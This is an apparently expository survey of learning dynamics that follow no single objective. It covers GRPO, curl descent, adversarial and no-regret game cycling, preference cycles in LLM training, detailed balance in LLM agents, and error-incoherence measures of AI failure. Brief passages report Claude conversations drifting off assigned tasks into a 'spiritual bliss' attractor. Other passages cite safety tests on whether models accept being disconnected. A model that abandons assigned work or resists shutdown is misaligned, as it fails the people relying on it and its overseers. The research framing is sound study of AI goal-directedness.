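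The original GRPO also divided each answer's contribution by the answer's length, and this does introduce rotation. Leaving the standard deviation aside, the average update over large groups is the slope of the mean of reward divided by length, minus p times the slope of the mean of 1/length. The second term is the slope of a function only if the slopes of p and of the mean of 1/length are always parallel. They generally aren't, since a model can learn to write shorter answers without becoming more accurate. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues noticed the more practical problem that dividing by length penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, and their own version of GRPO removes the division.

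These cases don't settle the question for AI agents that act over many steps. If developers train such agents on discounted rewards, the problem that Nota and Thomas identified can recur.

### Curl Descent

All of these rotations are side effects, but *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) adds rotation deliberately to see how much of it learning can tolerate. The motivation comes from the brain, where similar local signals strengthen some connections between neurons and weaken others. In the paper's learning rule, every connection changes by the amount gradient descent prescribes, but connections leaving selected neurons change in the opposite direction.

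The smallest version multiplies an input by w₁ and then by w₂, and has to match a "teacher" network that multiplies it by s. The two rules are:

| | Gradient flow | Curl descent |
|---|---|---|
| w₁′ | w₂(s − w₁w₂) | w₂(s − w₁w₂) |
| w₂′ | w₁(s − w₁w₂) | −w₁(s − w₁w₂) |

Both rules stop on the curve w₁w₂ = s, where every point is a perfect solution. Gradient flow returns to the curve after any small push. Under curl descent, a small displacement from the curve grows at the rate w₁² − w₂², so half of the solutions, those with |w₁| > |w₂|, are unstable.

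Curl descent also never changes w₁² + w₂², because the two weights' contributions cancel, so the weights move along a circle. If s is 1 and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), the circle is too small to meet the curve of solutions, and the weights circle forever without reaching one. If they start at (2, 0), the circle meets the curve, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 before falling to 0 near (−0.52, −1.93).

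Starting at (1.5, −1.5), gradient flow runs straight to (0, 0) and stops, because the slope there is zero even though the error isn't. From the same point, curl descent curves round to a solution with zero error. Rotation can carry the weights past a place where gradient descent gets stuck. The endless circles also mean that the metric Shoji and colleagues construct for successful learning rules cannot exist here.

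Ninou and colleagues calculated when the perfect solutions stay stable in large networks with one hidden layer, assuming random weights and no nonlinearity. Flipping connections into the hidden layer keeps them stable only if there are fewer than about 0.3 inputs per hidden neuron, and the share of flipped neurons makes little difference. Flipping connections from the hidden layer to the output keeps them stable only if at most half of the hidden neurons are flipped.

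The two layers also behave differently beyond these limits. In simulations with 220 neurons, too many flips into the hidden layer made the weights wander chaotically and ruined performance. With too many flips in the output layer, displacing the weights by only 10⁻¹⁵ from a perfect solution made the error spike, but the weights then reached another solution with low error. The researchers rescaled the weights after every pass through the data, so instability could not make them grow without limit.

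Rotation sometimes made learning faster. In nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, flipping the rule for one of the 1,010 weights beat gradient descent when there were at least 500 training examples. The advantage shrank as more output connections were flipped, but lasted until half of them were flipped. It vanished when the teacher's function became too complicated for either rule to learn well. These were small networks with a single output and random inputs, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it shows that a learner can reduce its error without following the slope of any function.

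Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, offer a way to describe such rules as optimizing. They look for the whole path of the weights that minimizes the sum of two terms, one for high loss and one for changing the weights quickly. Depending on how far ahead the learner plans, this gives gradient descent or a rule with momentum. To get rotation, they add a drift that the weights can follow without adding to this sum. This resembles Galley's treatment of friction, because the path rotates only if the rotation is built into the objective.

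### The order of examples

Even if every training step follows the gradient of a loss downhill, the final weights depend on the order of the steps. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the losses on two examples, and H₁ and H₂ the matrices of second derivatives of those losses. A step on example 1 changes the gradient for example 2 by about −ηH₂g₁, where η is the learning rate. Training on 1 and then 2 therefore gives weights that differ from those from the reverse order by about η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

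Suppose the two losses are (x − 1)²/2 and (x + y − 1)²/2, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the weights (x, y) start at (0, 0). Taking a step on the first loss and then the second leads to (0.19, 0.09), while the reverse order leads to (0.19, 0.10). The formula gives the same difference of 0.01 in y.

The order of examples is a third source of path dependence in training, separate from noise and momentum. It doesn't show that either loss lacks a potential, because the examples are inputs, like the magnetic field around a bar of iron, and changing the input changes the landscape. The average result of the two orders differs from a single step on the combined loss by η²/2 times the gradient of g₁·g₂, so random ordering slightly favors weights where the two examples produce similar updates.

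Small differences can grow when the landscape has many hollows. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied image classifiers at different points in training, finished training the copies on the same data in different random orders, and checked whether the loss stayed low on the straight line between the two results. For one small network, the loss stayed low if they made the copies after about 3 percent of training, but not if they made them at the start. A larger network needed about 20 percent. So the order of the data helps determine which hollow the weights end up in early in training, and later mostly affects where in that hollow they end up.

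Order also matters when developers adapt a trained language model to a new task. In 2020, Jesse Dodge and colleagues adapted BERT hundreds of times and found that the order of the examples caused about as much variation in test performance as the random starting values of the new weights. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 language models of up to 410 million weights, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Apart from a few outliers, models of the same size developed similarly.

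A network can keep a lasting record of the order of its training data even when overall performance is similar. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about a billion weights on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple linear test of the model's internal activity could then distinguish early facts from late ones with about 90 percent accuracy. The final weights contain this record, so anyone who has them can predict the model's answers without knowing its training history.

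### The path of training and the behavior of the result

Descending a loss describes how the weights change during training, so it doesn't establish whether the trained system pursues a goal. That depends on what the system does with its final weights, including in circumstances that training did not cover. For example, nearly perfect gradient flow can fit a straight line to rainfall records, and the resulting formula has no goal.

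A learning rule with no potential can also produce a goal-directed system. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by temporal-difference learning in the early 1990s and came close to the level of the best human players. We can predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying to win, even in positions it never met in training. The learning updates made its estimates of the chance of winning more consistent from one move to the next, whereas the program chose moves that led to positions where the estimated chance was high.

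## What happens when several learners train against each other?

TD-Gammon improved by playing against itself, so its opponent changed whenever it did. Other systems consist of two networks with opposed objectives. In a *generative adversarial network*, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each network's loss depends on the weights of both, so their combined updates may not follow the gradient of any single function, even if each network follows the gradient of its own loss exactly.

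### The smallest case

Suppose one player chooses x and wants the product xy to be low, while another chooses y and wants it to be high. The slope of xy in the x direction is y, so the first player changes x at the rate −y. The slope in the y direction is x, so the second player changes y at the rate x. Their joint motion is the circulating flow (−y, x), which has no potential under any metric. In the limit of tiny steps, they circle (0, 0) forever. That point is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

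With larger steps, the learners move away from the center. If the step size is 0.1 and they start at (1, 0), they go to (1, 0.1), which is √1.01 times as far from the center. Every later step multiplies the distance by the same factor, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same total time and increase the distance by only 5 percent.

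### Splitting a game in two

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separate the descending part of a game from the circulating part. They first list the slope of each player's loss with respect to that player's own variable. In the xy game the losses are xy and −xy, so the list is (y, −x), and the players move in the opposite direction. The second derivatives then form a matrix that shows how each variable affects each slope. In this game its rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

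Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same if we swap its rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players jointly descend a single function, and the game is a *potential game*. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, half the squared length of the list of slopes stays constant as the players learn. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game *Hamiltonian*, after the mathematics of frictionless mechanics. The xy game is Hamiltonian, so (x² + y²)/2 stays constant.

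Opposed interests don't always produce rotation. If the losses are x² + y² and −(x² + y²), one player's loss is the other's gain, but neither player's moves affect the other's slope. Together they descend x² − y².

Many games have both parts. The losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy give the same spiral as before, with w = 10. The spiral approaches the center if the steps are small enough, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradient descent was extremely slow with a step size of 0.01 and diverged with 0.032. Each step brings the players 0.5 percent closer to the center at the smaller size and takes them 2 percent farther away at the larger.

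Unlike the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition, this split is unique at each point and doesn't depend on the choice of a region. But it splits the matrix rather than the flow, and the two parts of the matrix come from two separate flows only if the antisymmetric part is the same everywhere.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues made a similar split for games with finitely many options in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010). In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. If both show heads, the loser gains 2 pence by switching to tails. The other player then gains 2 pence by switching too, and so on through all four combinations until both show heads again. The gains around this loop add up to 8 pence rather than zero, so no potential exists.

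Candogan and colleagues split any such game into a potential part, a circulating part they call harmonic, and a part that doesn't affect anyone's incentives. Potential games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, whereas harmonic games almost never do. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the split to score games by the size of their potential part, so a harmonic game scores 0.

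### A correction that points inward

Aird and Shovelain's *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (2020) proposes removing the circular part of people's preferences. Beth Barnes pointed out in a comment that this resembles the decomposition by Balduzzi and colleagues. But removing the rotation from the xy game would leave no motion. Balduzzi and colleagues keep the rotation and add a term that bends it inward.

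Let ξ be the list of slopes, H the matrix and A its antisymmetric part. By the chain rule, the gradient of half the squared length of ξ is Hᵀξ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In a Hamiltonian game H equals A, so this gradient is Aᵀξ. It is at right angles to ξ, so the usual motion conserves the squared length. Moving against Aᵀξ lowers the squared length, so the corrected players move against ξ + λAᵀξ, with λ positive.

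In the xy game, Aᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it turns (y, −x) into (x, y). The players move against this vector, so the correction adds −λ(x, y), which points straight at the center, to their motion. If λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the center by 0.906. After 100 steps, the distance is about 1/20,000 of its original value.

An earlier method used Hᵀξ for the correction. Balduzzi and colleagues show that it can lead two players to the top of a hill that both are trying to descend. Aᵀξ avoids this because it is zero in a potential game. It can still pull players toward an unstable equilibrium if the rotation is strong, so the full method checks for this and reverses the sign of λ when needed.

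They also tested the method on a small generative adversarial network that had to reproduce 16 clusters of points. With ordinary gradient descent, the generator produced only some of the clusters and later jumped between them. With the correction, it learned all 16.

The correction can make a player act against its own interest. At (−1, 0.5), the first player could reduce xy by lowering x, but with λ = 1 the corrected rule raises x. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want a stable result, whatever the players' losses. Computing one player's correction also requires the other player's loss function. A developer who trains both networks has it, but a player facing a real opponent might not.

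### Learners with no regret

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, found that players also circle when they use a learning method with a strong guarantee of success, so the circling is not just due to gradient descent being a poor way to play. The guarantee concerns *regret*, the average amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the learner did. Each learner keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and favors options with high totals, subject to a penalty that discourages extreme choices. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation.

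The regret of such a learner is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. With two options and the replicator's penalty, the constant is 0.69, so after 100 units of time the regret is at most 0.007.

Yet two of these learners may never settle down. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. They track the differences between the running totals. These differences change in a way that preserves volume, like the frictionless motion in Liouville's theorem, and conserves a quantity that keeps them bounded. If a patch of starting states never came back, it would sweep out unlimited volume, which is impossible in a bounded region.

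The theorem assumes continuous time. It extends to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game. The learners gradually abandon any option that no equilibrium uses, then wander among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomizing.

The players' average strategies approach equilibrium. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) reports that this also holds for a common version with separate steps, even though the current strategies move away from equilibrium. But averages are of little use to developers of language models, who would have to store and run every past version of the model, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out.

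The cycling depends on the learning rule as well as the game, so a different rule can stop it. "Optimistic" learners act as if the latest change in their slope will happen again, so they use twice the present slope minus the previous one. In the xy game with a step size of 0.1, this reduces their distance from the center to about 60 percent of the original in 100 steps. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimistic rule converges in games built from human preferences, provided that some equilibrium uses every option.

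### Is there a rule that always reaches equilibrium?

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers learning rules that are deterministic and continuous and depend only on the players' present strategies. It proves that for some games, no such rule has a recurrent set (in the sense of Conley's theorem) made up of exactly the Nash equilibria.

The example game has two players with three options each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. Some starting points must never lead to this loop, so the states on it cannot be the only recurrent ones. If every starting point led there, the whole space of strategies would shrink onto a thin ring around the loop. That would create a hole in a space that has none, which continuous motion of this kind cannot do.

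Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) stress in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a trivial rule can bring learners to equilibrium in every game, by picking one equilibrium and moving the players straight toward it from wherever they are. In the game with the loop, this rule fails the theorem's stricter condition. If it lets players rest at the other equilibria, small nudges can carry them along the loop and the rule then carries them back across the middle, so states in the middle become recurrent too.

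The theorem also relies on a coincidence in the payoffs, since almost all games have separate equilibria. In those games the trivial rule meets even the stricter condition. But Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the allowed gain is at most about 0.09, the impossibility holds for a range of games near the example. It does not apply to random rules, at least one of which is known to reach approximate equilibria.

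The trivial rule is impractical because someone has to find an equilibrium before using it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if any rule reaches equilibrium in every game and is easy to compute at each step, then an efficient way to find equilibria exists. They prove a weaker result, that if such a rule also had an easily computed Lyapunov function, finding an equilibrium would be no harder than finding a point where gradient descent comes to rest.

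### Taking the cycle as the outcome

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras have proposed defining the outcome of a game as the set of states where natural learning rules end up, whether or not the players settle on fixed strategies. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes this as an alternative "meaning of the game". The candidate outcomes are the recurrent pieces from Conley's theorem that play cannot leave, even with tiny nudges.

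These pieces are hard to compute, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested a substitute. They draw an arrow from one combination of options to another whenever one player would gain by making that switch alone. They then look for a group of combinations in which the arrows lead from any member to any other and never out of the group. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that the replicator equation always has recurrent pieces of the required kind and connects them to these groups. In Shapley's game, a well-known game with nine combinations, six form such a group, so under this proposal play should cycle among those six.

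For matching pennies it predicts almost nothing, because the arrows connect all four combinations in a loop and the group therefore includes every combination. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that the group also includes every combination in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which the players use all their options. The Nash equilibrium is more informative in these games because it at least gives the players' average behavior.

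Predictions based on the arrows can also be wrong. In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) construct a three-player game with a group of combinations that no arrow leaves, yet learners who start near it drift away. The arrows show which option each player prefers but not how strongly, and that strength also affects how the learners behave. Two sets of rewards that rank every player's options identically can therefore lead to very different long-run behavior. Abbadi and colleagues note that this affects AI designers who must turn an intended ranking into numerical rewards.

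### Cycles in training language models

Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Majority preferences can be circular even if each person's are consistent, as in the board's vote on three plans. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a circle is 1 in 18. With 30 answers, which make ten separate groups of three, the chance of at least one circle is at least 43 percent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of argument to show that circles become more likely as the number of answers grows. Real people don't rank answers at random, though.

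In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when developers repeat this training, using answers from the latest model each time. In the method they study, an answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under a reference model times e^(β × its chance of beating a sampled answer). The number β sets how aggressive the update is. The number α runs from 0 if the reference model never changes to 1 if it is always the latest model, and λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest model.

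Suppose three answers form a circle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. Near an equal mix of the three, every round multiplies the distance from that mix by √(α² + a²β²λ²/3). If α is 1, this factor is above 1 however gentle the updates are, as in the xy game with finite steps. Now suppose α is 0.5, all the samples come from the latest model (λ = 1), and each answer beats the next 70 percent of the time (a = 0.2). The model then oscillates only if β is above 7.5.

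Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory on real preferences, using a dataset in which people had scored answers on several qualities. They took four answers to each prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair of answers and converted the difference in scores into a probability of winning. This gave 118 circular sets of preferences and 4,924 with a clear order. They then simulated up to 3,000 rounds of updates. Raising α or βλ made the circular cases oscillate more and concentrated nearly all the probability on the best answer in the ordered cases.

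These calculations used four probabilities and did not involve training a language model. Choosing a quality at random for each pair created some of the circular cases. Even so, only about 2 percent of cases were circular, so loss of variety may be a more common problem than oscillation.

The evidence from models that train against each other is mixed. In R-Zero, one language model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report that R-Zero's gains typically stop or reverse after three rounds. They found that new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and called this "mode cycling". But the question writer could also have been settling on a few types of question, which would not be a cycle. When they penalized the question writer for repeating itself in this way and mixed old questions into the training, a small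 model's average mathematics score reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero and 42.6 before training.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles directly. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model repeatedly revised programs to find one that could beat earlier champions. A cycle was any three champions where the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The number of cycles fell by 77 percent when new programs had to compete against as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest.

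The programs also became better at the game in general. Over successive rounds, they beat or tied a growing share of 317 programs written by people, even when each had trained against only one predecessor. Cycling and progress can therefore occur together. The programs evolved without any training of the language model, whose weights never changed.

When learners train against each other, their results against each other may not show whether they are getting better or worse. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two small networks learned a game by playing each other. Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000, one network's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5 to 21.6 percent, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent.

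### The group and its members

A group of learners can thus circle indefinitely, or move away from its only equilibrium, without having a group objective. This doesn't show that its members lack goals. In the xy game, one simple objective predicts everything the first player does, even in situations that never arise in normal play. If someone holds y at 1, the player steadily lowers x, and at −1 the player steadily raises it. Anyone who knows both players' objectives and how they learn can also predict the circle. The no-regret learners circle too, though each does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done.

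An observer also can't infer the members' objectives from a potential for the group. For example, if one player adjusts x to reduce the loss x² + y² and the other adjusts y to reduce the loss −(x² + y²), they jointly descend x² − y², which is neither player's objective. To find out what one member is pursuing, the observer has to control what the others do and watch how that member responds.

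## Do trained language models move as if down a potential?

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but if a program keeps feeding the model's latest answer back as the next prompt, the answers trace a path through the space of possible texts. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that this motion comes close to detailed balance, with each transition about as frequent as its reverse. Each text would then have a potential, like a height, and the model would tend to move to texts with lower potential. They suggest that models may work by learning such potentials instead of rules and strategies.

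Whether the motion is reversible depends on what counts as one step. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) points out that a model that readily writes "This is a book" would almost never write the same words backward. Generated text is therefore irreversible when read word by word. Song and colleagues avoid this by treating each complete answer as a single state.

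### Words that add up to 100

In Song and colleagues' first experiment, a state is a word whose letters add up to 100, with A counting as 1 and Z as 26. A model is given one such word, such as WIZARDS, and has to reply with another, such as BUZZY. They collected 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

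Claude replied ATTITUDE all 3,500 times when prompted with PERSONAL, and replied PERSONAL 31 out of 3,542 times when prompted with ATTITUDE. If detailed balance holds, the potential of PERSONAL is 4.7 higher than that of ATTITUDE, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies.

But we can't use Claude's replies to test whether detailed balance holds. The only words it kept returning to were ATTITUDE and three others, and it moved between those three only through ATTITUDE. A system like this has no loops, so it satisfies detailed balance whatever its probabilities are.

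GPT-5 Nano's replies do contain loops. Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words in which the model had moved in both directions between every pair. For each set, they added up the logarithms of the transition probabilities around the loop in each direction. The two totals were equal within sampling error, as detailed balance requires.

### Formulas for water in pipes

In the second experiment, several language models proposed formulas to fit measurements of water flowing through rough pipes. A program showed a model an earlier formula, and the model proposed new ones. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. They found 620 loops of three formulas, which were also consistent with detailed balance.

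They also estimated a height for every formula. For pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions, they compared the difference in height with the logarithm of the ratio of the two transition probabilities. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Next they searched for a rule that could calculate a formula's height from its text. The best rule they found had 49 adjustable numbers. Of the 9,769 moves with a probability above 5 percent, 69.6 percent went to a formula that was lower according to this rule, 25.8 percent went to a higher one, and the rest stayed level. These percentages count each likely move once, however often it happened. In a settled system with exact detailed balance, counting every occurrence would give as many uphill moves as downhill ones.

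Formulas with lower potential did not necessarily fit the pipe data better. The potential therefore describes which formulas the models tend to write, not the objective the designers gave the program.

### How much the potential explains

Song and colleagues estimate heights by minimizing an action, which is a penalty that grows when likely transitions go uphill. For example, if a system goes from A to B with probability 0.8 and from B to A with probability 0.2, the penalty is smallest when A is log 4 higher than B. They call this a "least action principle", but it isn't the principle from mechanics, because the procedure varies the heights and doesn't compare the model's path with other possible paths.

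The procedure also produces heights for systems that violate detailed balance. For the three-state system that jumps around its loop twice as fast in one direction as in the other, it gives all three states the same height, which doesn't show the current. So the evidence for detailed balance has to come from the separate comparisons of pairs and loops.

Those comparisons leave out most of the data. In the word task, GPT-5 Nano moved between 8,805 pairs of words in only one direction, and between roughly 330 pairs in both. A loop counted only if all six of its transitions had appeared. With an average of about 31 replies per word, a transition with a 1 percent probability would be missed about three times in four. Loops with a strong current have rare reverse transitions, so they are the most likely to be missing. Song and colleagues also excluded pairs whose heights differed by more than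 about 10, because 20,000 replies are too few to measure such a difference.

They did check the one-way pairs and found that, under detailed balance, the missing transition would usually be rare enough to go unseen. But most of these pairs came from a transition that had occurred only once, so the check had almost no chance of revealing a violation.

Their control experiments are more informative. In one, the states were random strings of digits with no meaning for the model to use. They also worked out what correlation the same analysis would give if they scrambled the transitions, and what it would give if detailed balance held exactly:

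| Task | Scrambled | Measured | Exact detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe formulas, several models | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The result for random strings shows that language models don't automatically satisfy detailed balance. The formula task comes close to detailed balance, though the correlation falls to 0.82 for the formulas with the most data. The result for words starting with S is only a little closer to exact balance than to scrambled transitions.

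Even exact detailed balance would not show that a model moves toward a goal. Suppose a model ignored its prompt and drew every reply at random from a fixed list of words, some more likely than others. The chance of getting ATTITUDE and then PERSONAL would be the product of their two probabilities, and so would the chance of getting them in the other order. This model would satisfy detailed balance exactly, even if it had to avoid repeating the prompt. A word's potential would only reflect how rarely the model produces it. Song and colleagues suggest that the potential may measure "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal", but a model that only draws words from a fixed list would have a potential too.

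Preferring a reply is also different from having an aim in the world. If Claude were trying to bring about the word ATTITUDE, we would expect it to work the word into other tasks, or to find another way to produce it when someone blocked the usual one. The experiment measured only replies to one kind of request, so it didn't test for either behavior.

### Texts that keep coming back

Song and colleagues also started Claude and Gemini from 100 different words, including meaningless strings such as TTTTT, and let each run for ten steps. Claude reached ATTITUDE from 89 of them and Gemini from 99. Gemini then went back and forth between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE.

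Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of alternation in longer texts. They had language models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o mini's description of the filibuster alternated between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection".

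Wang and colleagues score this pattern as 1 minus the average difference between each text and the one two rounds before. Scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to about 0.86 for some Qwen2.5 models. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, but in a comparison of all 15 rounds, the odd and even versions formed separate groups. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models from round to round. It also appeared when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth.

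A two-step cycle can satisfy detailed balance, because a system that always alternates between A and B makes the two transitions equally often. A and B then have the same potential, and the system keeps moving between them forever. A one-way cycle through three texts would violate detailed balance. Wang and colleagues found that, after several rounds of paraphrasing, the earlier of two consecutive paraphrases was about as easy to predict from the later one as the later was from the earlier. This is roughly what balanced transitions would produce.

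Conversations between models can converge too. The 2025 system card for Claude 4, in which Claude's developer Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two copies of Claude talked freely for long enough, they tended to exchange gratitude and spiritual language and eventually fall nearly silent. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compared the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. Anthropic also reported that about 13 percent of automated tests in which the model had a task or a role reached this state within 50 turns.

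*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to sort conversations into six phases and counted the last two as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached spiritual bliss before the conversation was half over and stayed there.

The paraphrases and the conversations come close to passing Flint's test for an optimizing system. They reach a small set of texts from many starting points, and the paraphrases do so even when someone changes the prompt along the way. But feedback could produce this convergence without any aim. Suppose each reply is 10 percent warmer than the message before it. After 30 turns, the conversation would be about 17 times as warm as at the start, though neither speaker was aiming for that.

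An attractor describes where a conversation will go if nobody interferes. If bliss were a goal, we should also be able to use it to predict what a model does when reaching bliss requires an unusual step, such as turning down a task or choosing a more willing partner. The 13 percent figure is some evidence of a pull that competes with other tasks, but drifting off a task doesn't show that a model would overcome an obstacle to reach bliss.

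### Consistent errors and scattered ones

One could instead look at how models fail. A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while a confused model's errors should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error is more common. The title comes from an earlier essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

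They divide a model's error on a task into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of its answers around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and 20 of the attempts pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 2/3.

- The total error is the average squared distance from a perfect 1, which is 1/3.
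- The squared bias is the squared distance of the average from 1, which is 1/9.
- The variance is the remaining 2/9, so the error incoherence is 2/3.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family), using at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

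Hägele and colleagues found that, on every kind of task, error incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence, because scattered errors partly cancel out. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 showed no rise.

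Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer descended a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function in steps of fixed length, and the networks learned to predict its next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

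The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, not from inconsistency between repeated attempts. The networks always chose their most likely output, so a network that started twice from the same point would take the same path both times. If a network always stopped a little short of the bottom, whichever side it started on, its final positions would be scattered evenly around the bottom. Its error would then be all variance and no bias, even though it made the same mistake every time.

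### The dispute over the measure

Critics soon objected that harder questions draw longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain both the length and the scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues had partly addressed this by dividing the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but similar accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, since some questions may have several answers that look plausible only after a long argument. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning does not cause scattered errors by itself.

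The other main objection is that error incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can be high even when there is hardly any error. In the single-test example, it always equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 99 percent of the time scores 0.99 and one that always fails scores 0.

One of the researchers replied that they wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like, and that scattered failures would be less worrying than consistent ones. In their summary, revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues also say they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how often they happen. They use the term "error incoherence" to distinguish their measure from coherence in general, and call the relationship between error incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent". They still regard the results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more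 than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and add that generic dynamical systems are hard to turn into optimizers.

The reply is reasonable, but the measure still makes models of different ability hard to compare. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined how it works on multiple-choice questions, where it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, because its only departure from its usual answer is also its only error. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125. One that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, which is lower than the score of the model that is nearly always right.

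As models improve, there are fewer questions to which they give the same wrong answer every time. Those questions count toward the error but not the variance, so having fewer of them raises the score even if the model changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The rise in the score with model size is therefore weak evidence that larger models are less consistent.

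The finding about length holds up better, at least for software. Longer attempts failed more of the tests, which by itself would reduce error incoherence. Incoherence rose instead, so a larger share of the failures must have come from tests that the model sometimes passed.

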